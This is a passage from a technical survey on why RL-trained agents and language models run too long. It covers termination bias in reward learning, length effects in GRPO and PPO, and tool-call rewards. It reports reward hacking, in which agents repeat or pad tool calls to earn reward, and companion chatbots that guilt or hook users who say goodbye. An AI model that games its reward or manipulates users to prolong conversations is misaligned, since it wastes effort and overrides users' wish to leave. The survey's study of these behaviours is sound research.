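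Two of three GAIL implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. All three learned from the same demonstrations, so a published comparison between GAIL and another method may depend on which implementation the researchers used.

The pair also exposed a fault in a method that learns from preferences, where a judge picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour. The implementation compared stretches of equal length and ignored endings. Every step was worth the same, so all the stretches tied and the agent kept whatever reward its network started with. Some training runs matched the expert and others did no better than random.

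The software library imitation, which implements these methods, goes further. By default, it raises an error if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or the preference-based method on episodes of varying length, because when an episode ends reveals much of what the algorithm is supposed to learn. In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole falls over, so any constant positive reward teaches the agent to keep the pole balanced. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward teaches the agent to get there. A reward-learning algorithm can therefore solve either task by learning only whether the reward should be positive or negative.

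According to the documentation, absorbing states let every algorithm exploit this leak equally well but don't remove it. The recommended alternative is to run every episode for the same number of steps. A constant added to the reward then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the algorithm has to learn which states are good. Users can switch the check off, for instance to study the bias itself, or when the ending condition is trivial compared with the task, as with a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over.

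Fixed-length episodes make tests of reward learning fairer, but they cannot show whether an agent finishes on time, because the agent no longer controls when the episode ends. They can also make learning harder. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) used fixed-length episodes for simulated robots but not for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, where fixed-length episodes significantly worsened performance.

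### The bias in recent systems

The problem persists in current work, and designers often choose the reward sign that suits their task. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose reward formulas, tested 200 of them by training agents, and selected one that always lies between 0 and 1. It outperformed the standard formulas on MinAtar, where AIRL did poorly, probably because its mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end their games. But under the new formula, an agent that matches the expert earns 0.25 per step, which is a survival bonus. That suits games where the agent should stay alive, but the experiments include no variable-length task that the agent should finish quickly.

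*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes termination bias in simulated driving. A vehicle's episode ends if it crashes or leaves the road, and AIRL's mostly negative rewards often led agents to do so as fast as possible. An earlier system added 5 to every reward. The paper's method adjusts the offset throughout training to hold the average reward at a chosen target, because the discriminator gives lower rewards as it improves, which would otherwise weaken the incentive to stay on the road. On one dataset, this change cut an existing model's collision rate from 1.38 to 0.70 per cent, but raised its average error in final position from 8.5 to 9.1 metres. Setting the target too high made the driving less realistic.

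For a robot that should complete a task, the offset has to be negative instead. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tune pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls robots. They warn that positive learned rewards can lead an agent to "stay alive" and never complete the task. They describe a remedy that caps the reward and then subtracts the cap, so that the reward is always negative. This is safe when only success ends the episode, but if dropping an object also ended it, termination bias would return.

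Getting the sign of the learned reward right still doesn't make an agent faster than its demonstrator. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge that their method reinforces flaws in the demonstrations, such as hesitation. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) argues against adding a step penalty to correct this. Besides the risk that the agent learns to fail quickly, the learned reward keeps changing during training, so a penalty that is small at one stage may overwhelm it at another.

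Rewards learned from people's choices can also make an agent stop short of the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, note that people often choose a state for what it leads to, and that common methods then treat the state as valuable in itself. In their example, an agent passes through an intermediate state worth −1 to reach a goal worth a large amount, then waits a long time before it can try again. If the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, repeatedly reaching the goal earns about 0.97 per step. But if the learned reward mistakenly gives the intermediate state 5, staying there appears to earn 5 per step, compared with about 1.03 for going on to the goal. The agent therefore stays one step away from the goal indefinitely, with a true reward of −1 per step.

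## Can training that rewards only the final result still make language models run long?

When only the final result is rewarded, agents can't earn points by circling or staying alive. But *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers commonly train language models without discounting later rewards, so a late success earns as much as an early one.

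The reward can still affect length indirectly. If longer attempts succeed more often, training makes attempts longer, which is usually what the designer wants. But when short and long attempts are equally likely to succeed, they earn the same reward on average, so small details of the learning algorithm can determine how long the model runs.

Most of the evidence comes from models that solve maths problems in a single answer, without tools. They write the answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a step, and the finish action is a special token that marks the end of the answer.

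### How GRPO turns results into updates

Many of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model. The model first writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates each answer's *advantage*, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of the group:

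A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four of eight answers are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. If only two are correct, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58.

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, A. The update makes those tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers in the group, so each token in an answer of length L has a weight proportional to A/L.

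If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. Training on a problem that the model always solves therefore doesn't teach it to drop needless re-checking. Such groups are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training datasets. Only 46.9 per cent of the problems in one and 27.1 per cent in the other produced a mix of correct and wrong answers.

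### Dividing by the length of the answer

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, its answers grew steadily longer. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the growth may come from GRPO's division by length.

Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, spread evenly over its tokens. Each token receives a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Correct answers have positive advantages, so training favours the short ones.

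The penalties add up to 1 in both cases, but dividing by length still makes training favour long wrong answers over short ones. The standard formula for raising the expected reward adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing by length. Dividing them changes the update in the same way as dividing the advantage itself, as if the short wrong answer had scored −0.01 and the long one −0.001, instead of both scoring the same.

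Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant, such as the token budget, instead of the answer's length, and it stops dividing by the group's standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with both algorithms. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five maths benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, although the paper shows this in a chart without stating the size of the reduction. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

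*R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 training steps with GRPO, wrong answers averaged 295 tokens, up from 281 before training, while correct answers stayed at 212. The test used only 100 school maths questions, so the 5 per cent increase in length among the wrong answers could be chance.

### Negative rewards and the finish action

Fatemi and colleagues agree that GRPO lengthens wrong answers but reject this explanation. They object that although a longer answer's penalties are divided by a larger number, there are also more of them to add up. The two effects do cancel in the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. But an update depends on how the loss changes with each token's probability, and that effect still shrinks as the answer gets longer, so the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe remains.

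The alternative explanation is that training changes how likely the model is to take the finish action. The token that ends a wrong answer has a negative advantage, like every other token in that answer, so the update makes the model less likely to stop at that point. In a correct answer, the update makes stopping there more likely. This effect doesn't require division by length. However, the update also makes the other tokens in a wrong answer less likely, which makes stopping more likely wherever the model could have stopped but continued. The effect on the finish action alone therefore doesn't determine whether answers get longer or shorter overall.

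Fatemi and colleagues make a separate argument for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm on which GRPO is based. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected return at each token, and it calculates advantages from changes in that estimate. A parameter λ, often 0.95, controls how far back the final result reaches. If the final reward differs from the estimate by R, a token k places before the end receives about λᵏR. In a long answer, these advantages add up to about

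R + λR + λ²R + … = R/(1 − λ) = 20R.

The average over T tokens is 20R/T. With R = −0.5, the average penalty is about 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer, so a longer failure has a lower loss.

This argument also depends on dividing by length. Without the division, the total penalty would stay at about 10 for any long answer. PPO's definition doesn't include the division, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they checked. They suspect it came from code for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The division is harmless there because every block of text has the same length. The two papers therefore disagree less about PPO than about GRPO.

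To test the PPO argument, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed to solve, so every attempt earned a reward of −0.5. As its answers grew longer, the loss fell. They call this direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length, but the loss would fall whatever made the answers longer, because the same penalties are averaged over more tokens. A second run without dividing by the number of tokens would have made the test stronger.

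When GRPO was used on four problems the model failed to solve, every advantage was zero, and some answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The likely cause is an extra penalty for drifting from the original model, which tends to be lower for short answers. Problems the model can't solve can therefore make answers longer or shorter, depending on the algorithm.

Training on problems that the model sometimes solves can make answers much shorter, even without a length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model with PPO on just eight maths problems. Its average answer length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points on the three maths benchmarks and rose by 12.5 points on the science benchmark. They selected versions of the model that gave short but reasonably accurate answers, so these figures show what is possible rather than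 what a typical run produces.

### Removing the wrong answers from training

If penalties on wrong answers cause the growth, training only on correct answers should prevent it. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer. The same happened with a simpler method that made correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. When that method used only correct answers, the growth disappeared.

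However, without training on wrong answers, the model solved only 54 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 66 per cent when the simpler method used both right and wrong answers and 71 per cent with GRPO. The experiment also leaves both explanations possible, because removing wrong answers removes both the diluted penalties and the push against the finish action.

Mu and colleagues trained models with GRPO using only wrong answers or only correct ones, then measured how much accuracy the models lost when limited to 8,192 tokens per answer. The table shows the loss in percentage points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems.

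| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Only wrong answers | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Only correct answers | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Both | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Models trained only on wrong answers depended more on long outputs than those trained only on correct ones, as both explanations would predict, but less than the original models did. Penalties alone therefore don't always lead to longer answers. Training also limited answers to 8,192 tokens and counted any that reached the limit without giving a result as wrong. Such an answer contains no finish action, so penalising it only discourages the tokens that kept it going.

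### When the pressures cancel or reverse

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, argue that GRPO lengthens answers only when correct answers are already longer than wrong ones. An answer of L tokens contains L − 1 tokens that continue it and one that ends it. If each token carries the answer's advantage, the answer's net push towards length is A(L − 1) − A = A(L − 2). The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the −2 drops out of the total, leaving

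net push = Nσ(average correct length − average wrong length),

where N is the number of answers and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose half of eight answers are correct, with an average of 500 tokens for correct answers and 1,000 for wrong ones. The net push is 8 × 0.5 × (500 − 1,000) = −2,000, so answers get shorter. If the lengths were the other way round, answers would get longer. In this account, training strengthens whatever link between length and correctness the model already has.

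Han and colleagues' derivation gives every token in the group the same weight because it uses an averaging rule from DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. This rule divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each answer's length. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Liu, Chen and colleagues, who analyse the original GRPO rule. The count is rough, because it treats every ordinary token as a decision not to stop, although stopping is rarely a realistic option in the middle of a sentence.

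Measured answer lengths don't settle whether the formula pushes models towards longer or shorter answers. Fatemi and colleagues found that wrong answers were usually longer. On one maths benchmark, the small DeepSeek model averaged 3,518 tokens when correct and 11,519 when wrong. But those averages mix easy and hard problems, and hard problems tend to produce answers that are longer and more often wrong. The formula compares answers to the same problem, where the difference may be smaller or reversed.

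The original rule can also leave overall length unchanged. If correct and wrong answers have the same range of lengths, the preference for short correct answers offsets the preference for long wrong ones. This balance no longer holds once an attempt has gone wrong partway through, because nearly every continuation then leads to a wrong answer. Few correct answers remain to offset the penalties, so the division favours longer continuations.

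*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about balance and concludes that the length bias has little effect in GRPO. It finds a much stronger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), where the bias makes answers shorter. Both algorithms ignore parts of the training data whose probability has already changed too much, a safeguard called *clipping*. GRPO clips single tokens and GSPO clips whole answers, so GSPO discards far more text. With common settings, it also discards more wrong answers than correct ones. Most of what remains is correct, and dividing by length favours shorter correct answers.

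They trained a model that handles images and text with both algorithms, changing only the loss. Its answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. They then cancelled the division in GSPO by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length. In two text models, average answer length rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and from 6,757 to 11,014, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 2.9 and 6.9 percentage points. Removing the division had the opposite effect from the one in Dr. GRPO, as one would expect if correct answers dominated the updates. The claim that the bias is minor in GRPO has less support, because they never compared GRPO with and without the division.

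The training problems also affected answer length. Under GSPO, the image-and-text model's answers became shorter when it trained on one dataset and longer when the researchers added harder maths problems. A length trend in a single training run is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm's effect on length.

### Which loss each study analyses

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the name GRPO for different losses. The table compares the penalty for a 1,000-token wrong answer with the penalty for a 100-token one, assuming that both have the same advantage (or, for PPO, the same R) and clipping removes neither.

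| Loss | Penalty on the finish action | Total penalty | Analysed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO: average within each answer, then across answers | One tenth | The same | Liu, Chen and colleagues; Fatemi and colleagues; Samineni and colleagues; Liu, Yin and colleagues |
| DAPO's rule: average over all tokens in the group | The same | Ten times | Han and colleagues |
| Dr. GRPO: divide by a constant | The same | Ten times | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
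| PPO with λ = 0.95, averaged over the answer | One tenth | About one tenth | Fatemi and colleagues |
| GSPO | One tenth | The same | Liu, Yin and colleagues |

Practical advice also conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, attributes length bias to averaging over all tokens and recommends averaging within each answer first. Liu, Chen and colleagues identify that recommended rule as the cause. The guide is right that a long answer has more total influence when every token counts equally. But it also says that the penalty for a long wrong answer is spread thinly, which happens under the rule it recommends, not the one it criticises.

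Changing the average may not be enough to prevent overlong answers. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO's rule and no length penalty. The model's answers averaged over 12,000 tokens, and it scored 19.5 per cent on AIME 2024. With a length penalty, the best version scored 24.7 per cent with answers of about 6,600 tokens.

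The extra length did have some benefit. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common answer was correct more often for models that ran longer. But these models' individual answers also varied more, so a single attempt was no more likely to be correct, and sometimes less likely. Whether the longer answers are worth the extra computation therefore depends partly on whether the user takes one answer or the most common of many.

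### From single answers to agents

The dilution that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe can also occur in agents that take many steps, because the same averaging choices appear in their training. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the loss by the number of turns and then by the number of tokens in each turn. With an advantage of −1, each turn of a failed 10-turn episode receives a penalty of 0.1, while each turn of a failed 50-turn episode receives 0.02. *ATOD* (2026), which trains small agents, describes a version that divides by the total number of tokens the model generated in the episode.

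Dividing the loss by length doesn't necessarily make an agent take more steps. When training divides the loss by the total number of tokens, an agent can dilute a penalty as well by writing longer messages as by taking more turns. When training divides by the number of turns first, only extra turns reduce the penalty per turn. A result about the length of single answers therefore doesn't predict how many tool calls an agent will make.

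Agents also often fail by running out of steps without choosing the finish action. Fatemi and colleagues' argument about the finish action doesn't apply to those episodes. If other attempts at the same task succeed, the failed episode has a negative advantage, and the update discourages the actions that kept it going. This should push the agent towards finishing, unless the training software masks cut-off episodes from the update. The update doesn't discourage extra steps in this way when the agent finishes late but succeeds.

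Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*. They trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In one example, a model completed a task in 14 turns on one attempt and failed after 50 on another. The software averaged over all tokens, so the failure had 79.5 per cent of the weight in the update. They then gave each episode equal total weight by averaging over its own tokens first, as the original GRPO does for single answers. The success rate rose from 73.4 to 76.6 per cent in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 74.2 to 77.3 per cent in one with 3 billion.

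They also found that the software counted each episode's result once per turn when it calculated the group mean. For a 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure, that gives a mean of 14/64, or 0.22, instead of 0.5. Correcting only this error cut the smaller model's success rate to 38.3 per cent, probably because the wrong mean had been offsetting the failure's extra weight. With the wrong mean, the success contributes 14 × 0.78 and the failure 50 × 0.22, or about 11 each, before division by the standard deviation. With the correct mean, they contribute 7 and 25, so the failure dominates the update. Making both corrections raised the success rate to 82.8 per cent in the smaller model and 81.2 per cent in the larger one.

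On WebShop, a simulated online shop, making both corrections raised the smaller model's final success rate from 65.6 to 70.3 per cent but lowered the larger model's from 64.8 to 57.0 per cent. Successful and failed episodes are closer in length on WebShop, so unequal weights matter less. Most of these comparisons used only one training run per method, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The ALFWorld results show that dividing by length can help an agent learn, even though the same division favours long failures when a model gives a single answer. But the results compare success rates, which don't measure whether an agent stops promptly once it finishes the task.

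## What happens when tool calls or conversation turns earn reward?

A single reward at the end of a 50-step episode gives little information about which steps helped. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the basic learning rule weights every action by the same total return. A useful search and a pointless one in the same successful episode therefore get equal credit.

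In *TSPO*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much information an outcome reward loses when agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In 51,713 test episodes, an agent based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong answer 41,621 times. In 62 per cent of those failures, the correct answer had appeared in its search results. An outcome reward gives these failures zero, the same as episodes in which the search never found the answer. During training, at least 40 per cent of the groups of attempts contained only failures, from which GRPO learns nothing.

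Developers therefore add process rewards for useful steps. But an agent can easily repeat a tool call, and if it is rewarded each time, it can earn more by delaying the finish, as the boat did by circling for points.

### When an extra call pays

Suppose a question takes three facts to answer, a correct answer earns 1, and the agent can make up to 15 calls. One agent makes three calls, finds the three facts and answers. Another makes the same three calls, repeats them until it has made 15, and then answers. A third also makes 15 calls but never answers. The table shows each agent's undiscounted return under four ways of rewarding calls.

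| Payment for calls | 3 calls, correct answer | 15 calls, correct answer | 15 calls, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every successful call | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The same, capped at 0.3 in total | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 for each new fact | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 times the share of calls that found a new fact | 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

With a fixed reward per call, the agent that never answers earns more than the one that answers promptly. Adding a cap or rewarding only new facts removes this incentive, but neither gives the agent a reason to prefer three calls to 15. Only the reward based on a share falls when the agent repeats calls.

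Each remedy has a weakness. If a question needs only one fact, a cap of 0.3 still rewards two unnecessary calls. An agent rewarded for new facts can collect irrelevant ones, unless the designer knows which facts the task requires. Rewarding the share of calls that are good encourages the agent to do too little, because it can get the full 0.3 by making one good call and then guessing.

*S1-VL* (2026) reports an extreme case of doing too little. Its developers were training a model to reason about scientific images with tools, but their reward gave a perfect tool score to an answer that used none. The model learned never to call a tool. The developers then changed the score to zero for no calls, full marks for one call, and less for each call after that. They also added a bonus for using a tool at all.

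Another option is to reward tool use only when the final result is correct. *OpenReward* (2025) does this when training models to judge long answers. Removing the condition led to over-searching, while rewarding only the outcome led to "lazy searching". In the table, this condition would cut the third agent's return to zero. But with a fixed reward per call, the second agent would still earn 2.5 against the first agent's 1.3, so the condition also needs a cap on extra calls or a penalty for them.

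### A reward that ignored extra calls

In the clearest experiment on this problem, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (*One Policy Is Enough*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions by calling tools such as a molecular weight calculator. Each question came with a reference list of the calls needed to answer it, 3.15 on average. One version of the reward was *recall*, the share of reference calls the agent made with the right arguments.

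After 100 training steps, the agent made 18.33 tool calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97 per cent of episodes, it used up its budget without answering.

Repeated calls earned no reward, but extra calls weren't penalized, and each new one might match another item on the list. The reward also ignored the final answer, so the agent gained nothing by finishing.

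The researchers then tried three rewards that also measured *precision*, the share of the agent's calls that matched the list. They combined the two measures in a standard score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that makes only the three needed calls scores 1 on recall, precision and F1. If it adds 12 useless ones, recall stays at 1, but precision falls to 0.2 and F1 to 0.33. With these rewards, agents made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question, and every episode ended with an answer. Two of the three rewards ignored the final answer, so penalizing extra calls was enough to get the agent to finish.

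This solution requires a reference list for every task, and open-ended work rarely has one. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) also uses reference calls and warns that recall alone "incentivizes verbosity". For a task with four reference calls, the agent can make six before the paper's penalty starts, and the penalty then grows with each further call.

When there is no reference list, developers often have another language model judge the steps, and repetition can fool the judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward for coding agents that fix a fault and then test again. An agent can appear to do this by rerunning the same test command several times. The developers added automatic checks for repeated and empty commands. These checks can only subtract reward, so the agent can't exploit them to earn more.

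### The collapse in Fathom-DeepResearch

Some developers avoid these problems by rewarding only the result. *MUA-RL* (2025), for example, gives an agent a reward of 1 for completing the user's task and 0 otherwise, so that it can't earn reward for the form of its tool calls. But agents can repeat calls even when no call earns reward.

Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025) describe such a collapse in *Fathom-DeepResearch*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. The basic reward gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for following the required format. They report that agents trained this way improve at first, then make many more tool calls while both the training reward and the test results get worse. Eventually the agents repeat identical calls. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which gave "no incentive for efficiency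 or diversity in tool use".

They call this reward hacking, which usually means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. That label doesn't fit well, because the reward fell as the number of calls increased. The missing incentive explains why training didn't discourage extra calls in successful episodes, but not why the agent moved towards behaviour that earned less reward.

The paper also describes a training fault that could explain this. Tools return text unlike what the model normally produces, which can cause the model to produce malformed output. One error leads to others until every attempt in a group fails, and GRPO gets no learning signal from that group. The loss also averages over the tokens within each episode, which dilutes the penalty on long failures, as the previous section described.

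Singh and colleagues first changed the training algorithm without changing the reward. Their version, RAPO, drops questions that the model already answers correctly at least 90 per cent of the time and gives more weight to groups of attempts with mixed results. When every attempt at a question fails, RAPO replaces one with a recent success. In a later stage of training, they added a reward for individual tool calls. The table shows accuracy on four sets of search questions.

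| Training | SimpleQA | FRAMES | WebWalker | Seal0 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage, GRPO | 87.8 | 55.2 | 33.8 | 14.4 | 9,000 |
| Early stage, RAPO | 88.1 | 57.2 | 39.0 | 19.8 | 5,000 |
| Later stage, RAPO with basic reward | 88.2 | 58.2 | 43.2 | 21.6 | 5,500 |
| Later stage, RAPO with reward for calls | 90.0 | 64.8 | 50.0 | 22.5 | 14,500 |

RAPO cut response length by almost half and raised accuracy, even though the reward still gave no incentive for efficiency. In the later stage, the basic reward again produced responses of only 5,500 tokens. The missing incentive therefore can't have caused all of the collapse, and unstable training probably caused much of it.

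Under the new reward, GPT-4.1 labels each call as new or redundant. Checking a claim on one other page doesn't count as redundant, but further checks do. Leaving aside the 0.1 for format, a correct answer earns 1 minus the share of redundant calls, but never less than 0.5. A wrong answer can earn up to 0.4 for exploration, so it never earns more than a correct one. Half of the exploration credit comes from new searches and half from new page queries, after subtracting the redundant ones, and the credit stops growing at 8 searches and 16 page queries.

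These limits remove most of the gain from repeating a call, but they still allow padding. Suppose an agent makes ten new calls and five redundant ones before answering correctly. A third of its calls are redundant, so it earns 0.67. If it makes ten more new searches before answering, the redundant share falls to a fifth and the reward rises to 0.8, even if the extra searches weren't needed. Once half of the calls are redundant, further repeats don't lower the reward any further.

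Responses became 2.6 times as long with this reward, and accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points on average. The researchers wanted the agent to keep searching beyond 20 calls when a question required it, so the extra length was partly intended.

Repetition may also be hard to stop once it has started. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 episodes in which two newer Qwen models answered questions from GAIA, a test for assistants with tools, and judged that 68 per cent of the tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. It notes that repetition at the end of an episode often continues until the agent reaches the call limit and can no longer answer. A count of calls treats a repeat like any other call, so the paper's proposed reward penalises repeats twice.

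### Partial credit for failed searches

Ma and colleagues give partial credit without a judge. If the agent's final answer is right, every turn earns 1. If it is wrong, every turn up to the one in which the correct answer first appears in the search results earns a fixed amount, and later turns earn nothing. The method then compares each turn with the same turn in other attempts at the question.

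An agent can't gain by searching again after the answer has appeared, but nothing penalises finding it late. Suppose three attempts all give wrong final answers, although the first finds the correct answer in its search at turn 2 and the second finds it at turn 6. The third never finds it. At turn 2, the first two attempts earn credit, and each has an advantage of +0.71. At turn 3, only the second attempt earns credit, so its advantage is +1.41. Training therefore reinforces the second attempt's fruitless search at turn 3 twice as strongly as the first attempt's successful search at turn 2.

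In practice, this flaw didn't cause runaway searching. Responses started at more than 2,100 tokens and fell to between 1,700 and 1,900 during training. To exploit the flaw, an agent would have to learn to delay a discovery, which is harder than repeating a call. The best version gave partial credit only when every attempt in a group had failed, so the flaw disappears once the agent starts to succeed.

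Few controlled experiments compare episode length with and without process rewards, but those that exist suggest that process rewards tend to make agents search for longer. *Fathom-DeepResearch* reports a large increase, and Ma and colleagues report that agents trained only on outcomes often shortened their responses so much that they skipped necessary steps. The lazy searching in *OpenReward* fits this pattern. But the measured lengths are in tokens, not in calls made after the agent had enough evidence, so they don't show how much of the extra searching was needless.

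### Chatbots selected for long conversations

Conversation turns can earn reward too. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to make a chatbot that people would talk to for longer. They worked on Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters.

The researchers trained a small model on past conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. This method doesn't change the chatbot itself, but the researchers described it as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which would train the chatbot to produce such replies directly.

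In one live test, selecting replies this way increased the average number of user messages per conversation by 51 per cent. The team also tried predicting whether users would press a button to ask for a different reply, a sign of dissatisfaction. A 30-day test compared selecting replies by each prediction, and by both combined, with a chatbot that had no selection.

| What the model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
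|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring users back. The paper assumes that people talk for longer when they enjoy the conversation, but these results suggest that length was a poor measure even of the company's own goal. (The paper is also visibly unfinished, with an "X" in place of some minor results.)

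A long chat with a fictional character isn't necessarily a fault, because the conversation has no task to complete. Prolonging it is more clearly a problem when the user is trying to leave. If a user says "goodbye", a model that scores replies by whether the user writes back would tend to give higher scores to replies that prompt another message, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Replies to goodbyes

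In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They used GPT-4o to play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to keep the user talking, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something interesting to come.

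They found such attempts in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4 per cent is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31 per cent. These rates are for replies to scripted goodbyes. Between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of real conversations from three chatbots included a farewell.

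To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other manipulative replies had smaller effects.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led some people to answer the more forceful ones. Enjoyment wasn't why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to leave.

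In a separate experiment, people read these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Ratings were much higher for clingy replies and replies that told users they couldn't leave, but not for the "one more thing" reply. Complaints and cancellations may therefore do little to discourage the reply that is most effective at keeping users in the conversation.

### Trained incentive or product design?

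The audit by De Freitas and colleagues leaves open whether the apps' replies come from training or from developers' instructions. A company could train a model on engagement, or just tell it to sound reluctant when the user leaves. On apps with many characters, describing a character as possessive could have the same effect. A model might also copy such replies from human conversations, where people often say "leaving already?"

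The researchers' own experiment shows that these tactics don't require training, because the researchers wrote the farewell replies into the software themselves. Chai also provides weak evidence against the idea that selecting for engagement is the main cause. Two years after the company published its method of selecting replies for engagement, its app had the lowest rate of the five that used these tactics. The evidence is weak because the audit doesn't establish whether Chai still selected replies that way.

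A better test would keep an app's instructions the same and compare the model before and after training on engagement. Removing the instructions without changing the model would show how much of the behaviour comes from product design.

General-purpose assistants can also end their replies with hooks. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a model used in ChatGPT, that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* describes "cliffhanger hooks" in the earlier replies but gives no count of them.

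Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI released a new default model that avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. OpenAI evidently saw the habit as worth correcting, but that doesn't mean a reward for longer conversations caused it, since training a model to be helpful can also lead it to offer more help. Counting questions alone wouldn't measure the problem, because a question at the end of a reply is useful when the assistant needs the answer to do the task.

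## Do language-model agents stop when the work is done or hopeless?

Faults in rewards and training algorithms explain why an agent might run too long, but not how often agents do. Researchers can measure how often more easily for finished tasks, because they can check afterwards when the work was first complete. They can rarely tell whether one more attempt at an unfinished task would have succeeded.

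### Carrying on after the work is done

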